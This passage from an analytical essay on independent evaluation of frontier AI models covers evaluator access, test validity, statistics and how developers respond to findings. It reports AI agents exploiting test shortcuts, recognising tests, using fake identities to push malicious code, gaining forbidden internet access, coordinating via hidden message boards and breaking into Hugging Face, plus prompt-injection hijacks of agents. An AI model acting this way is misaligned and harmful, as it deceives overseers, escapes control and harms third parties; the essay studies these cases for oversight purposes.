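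Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can ask for more as they work, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff take part. In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The two organisations plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

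The main worry about these promises is that an evaluator could spend months in a developer's office and still be unable to prove anything to the public, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests.

When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days on site to analyse a huge number of records, so they handed much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also couldn't question the model or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They asked OpenAI how it had put the records together and requested a fuller set after finding gaps, which might have been harder off site.

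Evaluators may also learn something they can't publish. Apollo can't use what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before it could report this. The rule protects OpenAI and readers from unverified claims, but it makes access to the logs much more important than access to the engineer. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can still tell readers that it declined.

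Transluce faces a stricter limit because it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the company's most capable. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, but outsiders won't be able to check whether it does.

Charnock and colleagues propose stronger terms, many of them similar to those in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter. A developer that refused a request for access would have to give a specific reason, and evaluators would work inside the company continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would get more evidence from their access under these terms, but they would need far more staff than they have now. Regular visits under good terms may therefore be more realistic for most developers in the next year or two.

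### Why developers set limits

Developers worry most about theft. An evaluator working from its own office needs passwords or keys, which criminals or a foreign government could steal and use to copy the model or remove its safety controls. Deeper access also exposes trade secrets even when nobody breaks in. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and other details of its design, and an evaluator that works for several developers may carry one company's ideas to another.

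Having evaluators work on site, using the developer's own devices in a secure room, can make theft less likely. European Central Bank inspectors already work this way, in lockable offices with read-only access to a bank's systems. In American patent cases, experts examine a company's source code on a secured computer and can't take copies away. Some senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised, and evaluators could accept a similar rule about joining a developer's competitors. Security is therefore a better reason to control where evaluators work and what they take home than to keep them from seeing important evidence.

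Speed is a harder problem because a longer evaluation can delay a release and takes up the developer's staff time. The developer may also change the model during those 20 business days, leaving evaluators to test a version that nobody will use. Developers could give evaluators earlier copies to build and debug their tests on, and save the last week for repeating the most important tests on the final version. This would spread the work out, but the developer would have to involve evaluators before it knew whether a model was worth releasing.

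Developers may also fear embarrassment and lawsuits. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could order the same for an evaluator's notes. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers will largely have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would not reassure anyone.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it needs a deadline. Otherwise, a developer could postpone a bad report by continuing to work on the fix.

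### Testing without showing the model or the questions

Evaluators also have confidential material, such as SecureBio's private questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Position* that outside evaluation needs "mutual privacy", meaning that the developer's model and the evaluator's test are both protected.

Secure computation might let developers and evaluators check a model without showing each other confidential material. One method uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The developer puts in its model, the evaluator puts in its questions, and the enclave runs the test and releases only what both have agreed to, such as the overall score. Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, would let a developer prove a fact about its training data, such as that it contains none of the test questions, without showing anyone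 the data.

CAISI's joint research with OpenMined, announced in March 2026, is meant to develop such methods. According to NIST, the research will use OpenMined's software, including PySyft, and will inform voluntary standards. The research doesn't oblige any developer to take part.

Charnock and colleagues also note that secure enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time, and that the tools probably need to become more efficient before people can use them reliably at scale. Secure computation suits a fixed list of questions with clear answers. It is less helpful to a red-teamer who needs to read each reply before deciding what to try next, or to an investigator who doesn't yet know which records to request. Evaluators would also need proof that the model in the enclave was the one customers would get.

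### Researchers without a contract

Independent researchers can test a model once it is public, but they may face legal risks. For example, trying to make a chatbot reveal personal information from its training data could break the developer's terms of service, and the developer could close the researcher's account or sue. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), lists claims over copyright, breach of contract and bypassing a system's controls among the risks to researchers.

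The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a rule that protects researchers who act in good faith. In software security, many companies already publish similar rules for reporting flaws, and some pay people who find them. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account of a workshop that October, describes broad agreement among speakers that AI evaluators needed more legal protection. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing protections cover security testing, but the law should also explicitly cover tests for problems such as discrimination and harmful answers. For example, a researcher who showed that a chatbot gave worse medical advice to women might not count as a security tester.

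Researchers also lack an agreed way to report what they find. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind told the workshop that it often isn't clear whom to notify when a flaw affects both a model's developer and the companies that build products on it.

Protecting researchers is difficult because a criminal looking for jailbreaks can claim to be one. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended protecting only those who follow established good practice, and warned against leaving nobody liable for harm. A safe harbour might, for instance, require researchers to report dangerous flaws promptly and avoid looking at other users' data.

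Developers could promise such protection themselves, and a company that wanted outside scrutiny would lose little by it. A law would also cover researchers whose findings a developer would rather not see. Either measure would let many more people look for problems after release, including those who can't get a contract or don't want to sign one, though it wouldn't give anyone access to an unreleased model.

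## Whether the tests measure what they claim to measure

An evaluator with full access to a model, plenty of time and no conflict of interest can still run a bad test. Anyone who wants the state to approve testers therefore has to say what the approval would cover. The state could perhaps approve a tester of frontier models to run a particular test properly. Approving one to declare a model safe would be much more ambitious, and UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, took the view that the science was too young for that.

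Testers can also show that a model can do something more easily than they can show that it can't, because a failure may only reflect weak elicitation, a broken tool or an impossible task. They can therefore report that a model has a dangerous capability with more confidence than they can report that it lacks one, but customers and regulators mostly want assurance that it lacks one.

### How hard the tester tries

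UK AISI raised a model's budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the words and parts of words a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI cites this case in its May 2026 guidance for evaluators and concludes that such a score describes what the model can do on that budget, not the most it can do.

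The software around the model, which evaluators call the harness, also affects the score. It gives the model its tools, keeps track of its work and may let it retry a failed step. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's long cyber exercises when the harness preserved the relevant parts of earlier work as the record grew, so a simpler harness would have made the model look less capable.

Even a correct score can make a model seem safer than it is. Suppose a model completes an attack in one attempt out of 20, and each attempt costs $50. An attacker who can keep trying would pay about $1,000 on average for a success, even though the success rate is only 5%. OpenAI suggests that evaluators report the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

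Tests can also make a model look better than it is. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. Testers can cause a similar error if they adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, so UK AISI keeps separate questions for each purpose.

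### Wrong answers in the answer key

Humanity's Last Exam, which Scale AI created with the Center for AI Safety, has 2,500 very difficult questions on many academic subjects. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, reviewed the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers to those questions.

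One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists had made only a few atoms. Radon, a sensible answer, would have been marked wrong, although oganesson may not be a gas at room temperature and chemists doubt that it behaves like the other noble gases.

The makers probably added to the problem by keeping the questions that leading models got wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions and 100 of them have a wrong official answer. If the models answer 80% of the 900 sound questions correctly, the makers keep only 180 of those. They also keep nearly all the faulty ones, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. The exam would then have about 280 questions, more than a third of them faulty. Experts reviewed the real exam's questions, but FutureHouse pointed out that reviewers didn't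 have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

The makers responded with their own expert review of questions in biology, chemistry and health. They reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, which they considered normal for such a difficult test, and they started a version that they revise over time. Some of these cases can fairly be called disagreements, since specialists do disagree at the edge of their subjects. FutureHouse is also something of a competitor, because it has its own biology benchmark, LAB-Bench.

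But 18% is still a lot. If that share of the official answers were wrong, a perfect scientist would score about 82%, and a model that scored 95% would probably have memorised some of the mistakes. The errors matter much more when a regulator sets a passing mark than when someone compares two models, since both models would lose marks on the same questions.

Checking Scale's finances or its researchers' qualifications would not have exposed these errors. Somebody had to check the answers.

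### An accidental head start

UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, with the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The institute's earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find. According to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy tests whether a model can find and exploit a way in when nobody has planted one.

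The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without login details for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

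The models had an easier start than the institute had intended. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a wrongly configured router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, though they still had to break into the internal systems.

The test is therefore poor evidence that the models could have got in from outside. It is still good evidence that they could defeat the inner defences, which required them to form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools. The comparison between models is also still valid, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and made no progress.

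UK AISI described other differences between Zero Energy and real companies. The simulated company used no cloud services, though most real companies do. It had automated protection on its computers but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. The institute had also turned off some of Windows' defences because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. In other ways, the task may have been harder for the models than attacking a real company, because Zero Energy had no careless employees or forgotten old software. A better harness, a bigger budget or human help might also have improved the models' results.

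The institute said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. One way a model can meet OpenAI's definition is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal. In Zero Energy, the models got only a goal, and the target was hardened. It is less clear that they carried out the attack from beginning to end, because the router error let them skip part of the beginning. But wrongly rating a model "Critical" would probably do less damage than wrongly clearing it, so OpenAI had good reason not to wait for a perfect test. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute also expects to test other developers' models.

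### Models that recognise a test

In January 2026 Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the next month. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model stated so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought it would learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo therefore declined to give a formal assessment, as Anthropic disclosed in the system card.

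This was the right decision, and probably an awkward one for an evaluator that wanted more work from Anthropic. A less careful tester could have truthfully reported that it had found no serious problems and let readers draw the wrong conclusion.

Apollo later tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead the developer to remove some of the model's knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, against 0% in the comparison cases.

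A model that detected Apollo's test for deliberate failure would have an incentive to answer correctly, even if it might behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI therefore advises caution in interpreting the result. Evaluators can count only the signs of awareness that appear in the reasoning they read, so 52% may be an underestimate.

Without access to the model's reasoning, Apollo would have seen only excellent scores and no reason for doubt.

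### When a test reaches real people

Models can also treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, while comparing two simulated networks, UK AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. The models had access to the open internet, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

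In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only someone's vigilance had prevented it.

The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general monitoring of the institute's systems because it had no monitoring designed for these tests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the agent's limits, but some agents with correct instructions also went beyond their limits.

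UK AISI had allowed internet access to make the test realistic, since a human attacker would have it. It now requires a specific justification for allowing it, and is adding live monitoring and checks that a model can solve each task as intended. These changes will make some tests less like a real attack, but the people an agent might target never agreed to take part. UK AISI (2026) reported in October that it had done extensive work on security since the incident.

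The same month, American agencies led by CISA and the NSA published voluntary guidance on securing the environments where developers test models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Anyone who approves testers should check how they contain a model as well as how they score it.

It was unclear at first whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in simulation for the institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that an attack would harm real people.

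They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can still hurt them. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models recognising the test.

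### Tests unlike real use

Many cyber tests examine one skill at a time. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the institute's expert-level tasks of this kind. The institute also tested the model on a complete 32-step attack on a simulated company, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

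If a model had a 95% chance of completing each step of a 32-step task and couldn't retry, it would have only about a 19% chance of finishing. A test of separate skills can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is. It can also miss dangers that appear only in long tasks, such as an agent deceiving people after it gets stuck.

Private evaluators have tried to get closer to real conditions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category. UK AISI's report that the same model had solved Zero Energy in every completed run could easily give the impression that no network was safe from it. Irregular's results suggest a more uneven ability. (The model also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that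 what people find difficult is not always what a model finds difficult.)

*When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by Britain's science department (DSIT) and cyber security centre (NCSC), describes weekly sessions in which staff used frontier models to look for weaknesses in public government code. It warns that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model will find and fix real flaws. Such trials are slow and hard to compare with one another, but they help show whether the quicker tests predict anything useful.

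Tests of safeguards have a related problem, because real attackers adapt to the system they are attacking. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test whether people could hijack its coding agent by hiding instructions in material the agent read. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. A researcher, Johann Rehberger, then designed an attack for that particular system and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*). The firm's result could be accurate for its 72 scenarios and still be a poor guide to how the agent would withstand an attack designed for it.

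### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts to get a harmful answer from a model and never gets one. If the model gave harmful answers 1% of the time, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. But a 1% rate would still mean about 10,000 harmful answers in a million uses.

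This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of runs without a failure. To lower it to one failure in a million, the tester would need about 3 million such runs. Few outside evaluators could afford that, and they would have to start again whenever the developer changed the model.

The same calculation is more useful when a model keeps succeeding. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which means, at 95% confidence, that its success rate is at least 78%. A dozen runs can show that a model usually succeeds at something, but far more are needed to show that it almost never will.

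The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Anthropic's outside firm made 720 runs, which would put the upper limit at about 0.4%. But if repeating a scenario always gave the same result, the firm effectively had only 72 observations, and the limit would be about 4%. In UK AISI's July tests, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so those runs were not independent.

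The upper limit on the failure rate also depends on the grader, the person or program checking the answers. If the grader missed half of the failures, the limit after 300 apparently clean runs would be about 2% instead of 1%.

A bigger sample doesn't help if the test differs from real use. The limits of 0.4% and 4% are both far below Rehberger's 60 to 80% because they apply only to attacks like those the firm tried. A certificate that gave the limit without describing the attacks would be more misleading than one with no number.

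### What developers report about their tests

Readers can't judge any of this unless the published report describes the test properly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three developers' reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, a report should state, among other things, how many questions the test had, how the tester elicited the model's abilities, and what result would have changed the conclusion.

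The study, published in October 2025, looked at the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. In particular, no report included a sample question, fully described the elicitation, or gave a specific result that would have proved its conclusion wrong.

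The reports were also inconsistent. The one on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test but only 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind's report met at most 5 of 19 for any test. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and came close on the others. The comparison on the virology test favoured the model because the experts had taken a harder version.

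The choice of version also affected OpenAI's results. OpenAI's report used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test that asked for a single correct answer, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later used its recommended version, which requires the model to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have thought that o3 was no better than o1 at solving virologists' laboratory problems.

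The developers wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available. Judging them took some discretion, so two people assessed most of the tests separately, and the developers could object to the findings. Three reports from spring 2025 can't show how developers report their tests now, and the researchers thought reporting was becoming more detailed. But many of the omissions would have been easy to fix, since each developer included useful details that the others left out.

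In its May 2026 guidance, which covers more than chemistry and biology, OpenAI asks evaluators to state exactly what claim they are testing and recommends a different set-up for each kind of claim.

| Claim | Set-up | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task | The strongest one that a capable user might realistically build | The tools, budget and cost, and why the set-up suits the claim |
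| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with harnesses chosen in advance | Everything the models had in common, and known limitations |
| The safeguards are strong enough | The strongest realistic attack | The safeguards tested, the method of attack and the effort allowed |

OpenAI also wants evaluators to give evidence that the result is valid. They should check whether the model took shortcuts, refused to answer, had seen the questions before or deliberately did badly, and whether any tasks were impossible. They should explain how any problems affected the score.

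This is good advice, and UK AISI followed much of it in its report on Zero Energy, which gave the models' costs, the state of their safeguards and the router mistake. But OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models. It gives evaluators instructions on elicitation and asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding tool. Codex is a sensible choice because customers use it, but an independent evaluator should try other tools too. The guidance also does not settle how outsiders should test whether a model is misaligned, and evaluation awareness causes the most trouble in those tests.

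### Whether the science is ready for certification

Although evaluations couldn't certify safety, UK AISI thought they gave developers a strong reason to improve their models and helped governments prepare. Certifying safety would require knowing which test results should count as dangerous, whether quick automated tests missed things that experts would find, and how close any test could come to showing a model's full ability. UK AISI was still working these out.

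That assessment is now about two years old, and testers can now measure some abilities in far more realistic conditions. But models have also improved quickly, and UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer. A rule that made Zero Energy the official test would already need revising, because both of OpenAI's newest models solve it every time, so it can distinguish them only by speed and cost.

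People who want standards now can reply that standards will improve only if people use them. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, expect AI to follow more mature industries, in which trained, independent professionals work to established standards. They built a process for outside assessors, with interview questions, a scale for rating an organisation's practices and a template for the final report. They tried it on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing.

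The trials were encouraging, though Kim and colleagues acknowledge that larger and longer ones are needed. But neither system was a frontier model, and a housing agency can find out fairly soon whether its tool is treating applicants badly. If nobody checks the results, people can use a bad standard for years without improving it. Kim and colleagues also cite research which found that about two-thirds of existing tools for responsible AI had not even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

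METR's work on time horizons is a better example of a frontier-model testing method that has improved through use. METR applies the same tasks and scoring to different models. When it expanded the tasks and changed its testing software, it explained the changes and retested models. Readers could then see whether a longer time horizon came from a better model or a different test.

Approval could start with good testing practices, which stay useful longer than any particular set of questions. Before it gets access to a model, UK AISI, for example, writes down its methods, scoring rules and the kinds of claims it expects to make. A tester that did the same, disclosed its budget and had somebody else check its answer key could reasonably be approved for a specific kind of test. Its certificate would state that it had carried out the test properly and what the test could have missed.

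Judging whether a model is safe from catastrophic misuse is harder than rating bonds, because testers can't easily learn from their mistakes. Investors eventually find out whether a highly rated bond defaults, but a biological attack would be an unacceptable way to find out that a test was too easy. Testers of biological risks will have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how much a model helps novices with harmless laboratory work. Cyber testers are better placed, because they can compare their predictions with what models do on real software and with the attacks that companies report.

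## Whether evaluation results change what developers do

However good a test is, it has an effect only if someone acts on the result. Before a release, that is usually the developer, which has spent heavily on the model and wants to sell it.

Gabriel Alfour advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence. He thinks outside evaluation does more harm than good. In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, he examines a document in which Apollo Research explained how it expected its work to reduce risk. The document's first two assumptions were that regulations would require independent audits and action after a worrying result. Alfour replies that no such regulations exist, and that he knows of no model that an outside evaluation has blocked, delayed or restricted before release.

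The first assumption has begun to come true, since Illinois will require audits from 2028. The second mostly hasn't, because neither the Illinois law nor California's two laws make a release depend on what an auditor finds, and the bills that would let the federal government block a model haven't passed. Hatheway (2026) made a similar complaint about the administration's plans in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, a month before Executive Order 14409, arguing that reviewing a model "without consequence" isn't meaningful oversight.

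Alfour also objects that testing puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. If a developer may release a model unless an outsider shows that it is dangerous, every weakness in the tests helps the developer, because an inconclusive result doesn't block the release. Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show the government that a new medicine is safe, and since 1962 that it also works, so they can't sell a drug if its trial is inconclusive.

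Testing may also make a release look approved. In Alfour's experience, people take evaluators' silence about human extinction as a sign that the situation isn't urgent. Mentioning METR's testing in a system card could have a similar effect, even if METR had only a few days and couldn't interpret the results. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers tended to want METR to promise to test all their models, "so that we can say we've run an eval on them". She said METR had turned down some arrangements that it didn't think would provide meaningful assurance.

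In the same interview, Barnes made the remark that critics quote most readily, that she wouldn't describe anything METR had done so far as "actually providing meaningful oversight". Torchbearer Community, a group that Alfour co-founded, repeats this in a guide to evaluations without explaining when or why she said it. The interview dates from about early 2025, and Barnes was correcting people who thought METR had a formal arrangement to test every company's models. She explained that METR had worked under confidentiality agreements, with no formal permission to warn anyone, and was trying out what proper oversight might look like. METR had already said much the same about its early work on GPT-4 and Claude in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*.

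The quotation is therefore accurate but old. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided non-public information for METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 and let METR publish without their approval. METR can now warn the public in some cases, but it still can't make a developer act on the warning.

### Harm before release

Apollo has argued that a test just before release comes too late for some kinds of harm. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that release was "no longer the important barrier for harm". Axios quotes him as saying that a smart model with bad goals would already do damage during training or internal tests.

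Barnes had made this argument more than a year earlier. She thought the best time to decide was before training a new model, when a developer could check how close its existing models were to a danger threshold and whether better safeguards would be ready in time. Once a company had paid for the new model, she argued, everybody there would want to try it.

She even thought delaying a release could be harmful if it left the company privately using a model far stronger than any outsider had seen. Outside experts can examine a released model and warn about any dangers, and the developer can usually withdraw it unless it is open-weight.

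This argument is strongest for models that might act against their developers. For misuse, release still matters a lot, because a terrorist can't ask a model for help while only the developer's staff can use it (unless somebody steals it). Withdrawing the model a month later wouldn't undo the help it had already given. Outside testers therefore need to test for biological risks before release and look for misbehaving agents much earlier, which is more work than most of them can manage now.

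METR's Frontier Risk Report was an attempt at the earlier kind of test. According to PulseAugur's *METR*, a summary of the report, developers' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, copies that run outside the developer's control. METR didn't think these deployments could withstand serious security measures. Two months later, OpenAI's agents were attacking another company. The report had been right about the general danger, but a security team can't work out from a general warning which server to fix, and no law required OpenAI to respond.

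### What the Belfer Center counted

The best available figures on how developers respond to evaluations are in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations on frontier models, covering March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

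Most of these findings didn't call for a response. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response on the public record.

A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly credit the finding. A developer that fixed a reported problem without telling anyone would therefore count as not having responded. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the true share with a response would be 57% instead of 14%.

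The 14% could also overstate evaluators' influence, because a developer might credit an outsider for a change it had already planned. The study could count only published findings, so it may have missed successes, where a developer fixed a problem before release and saw no need to publicise it, as well as failures that a contract kept secret. Charnock and colleagues warn that exit clauses let a developer block publication of adverse findings, so the public learns only that a review took place.

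Developers' own reports don't help much in tracing how test results affect their decisions. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods. A researcher may therefore be unable to match a safeguard to the test that prompted it.

Some of the 154 may also have needed no response. For example, a developer could reasonably ignore a new jailbreak for a model it was about to retire. But 154 is a lot of serious findings, and a company that had fixed a problem or decided not to could usually say so in a sentence. The study is good evidence that developers rarely explain what they do with outsiders' findings, but much weaker evidence that they ignore them.

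Governments didn't do much better than developers at acting on evaluation results. The researchers found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, with binding action in only one case. They compared evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes.

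### Three developers' decisions

The clearest case of a finding that led to a fix concerns ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser and other tools on a customer's behalf. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in it. By combining them with an attack that hijacked the agent, CAISI could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

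A fix that quick is unlikely to be a coincidence. If OpenAI would otherwise have found and fixed the flaws by itself at some random point in the next 100 working days, the chance of its doing so on the first day would be only 1%. But the product was already on sale, the repair was presumably easy, and OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to make it, since few customers would want an agent that strangers could take over.

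Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic released the model in May 2025. That version schemed and deceived people so often in the tests that Apollo advised against releasing it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic released a later version. It published Apollo's advice in the system card and said that later training had largely dealt with the problem.

The published account doesn't show whether Apollo's evaluation changed the outcome, made Anthropic more confident in a decision it had already taken, or had no effect. Anthropic's own tests had found related problems in early versions, including a readiness to follow harmful instructions, so it might have retrained the model anyway.

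Apollo declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often recognised the tests. Apollo's doubts seem not to have affected the release, since nothing public suggests that they delayed it or changed the model.

Anthropic may have had enough evidence of its own, and Apollo hadn't found that the model was dangerous. But Alfour worries about cases like this. If AI models were regulated like medicines, Anthropic would have had to resolve an inconclusive result before selling the model.

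Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and I chose them partly because they differ. Still, I wouldn't be surprised if developers responded most readily to precise findings about flaws that are easy to fix. CAISI could show OpenAI the flaw, but Apollo could only tell Anthropic that nobody knew how to interpret a test.

### METR investigates an accident

After the July 2026 break-in, evaluators had a different job, which was to work out what had gone wrong after the harm was done. On 28 July METR published a proposal for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to establish what the agents did and why, whether particular training had caused it, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks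 or months.

The next day METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on something much smaller. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had asked them to do the analysis. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access |
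| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; rebuilding the affected system also wipes the message board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, and says so publicly the next day |
| 29 July | METR and Redwood agree terms and begin work at OpenAI |
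| 26 August | OpenAI, and METR with Redwood, publish separate reports |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out seven questions the investigators had to answer. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's repairs would work. It also excluded what the agents did after 13 July, including taking over part of OpenAI's own research systems.

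METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR could describe the general terms and say whether anything important to its conclusions was missing. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, while METR's private report to the company contained more than 100.

The investigators began with about 285 records of individual agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and ended with about 1,300. The extra records helped them correct at least one misunderstanding. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that was handing out much of the work.

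### What the investigators found

OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden "flag". The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some of them found each other.

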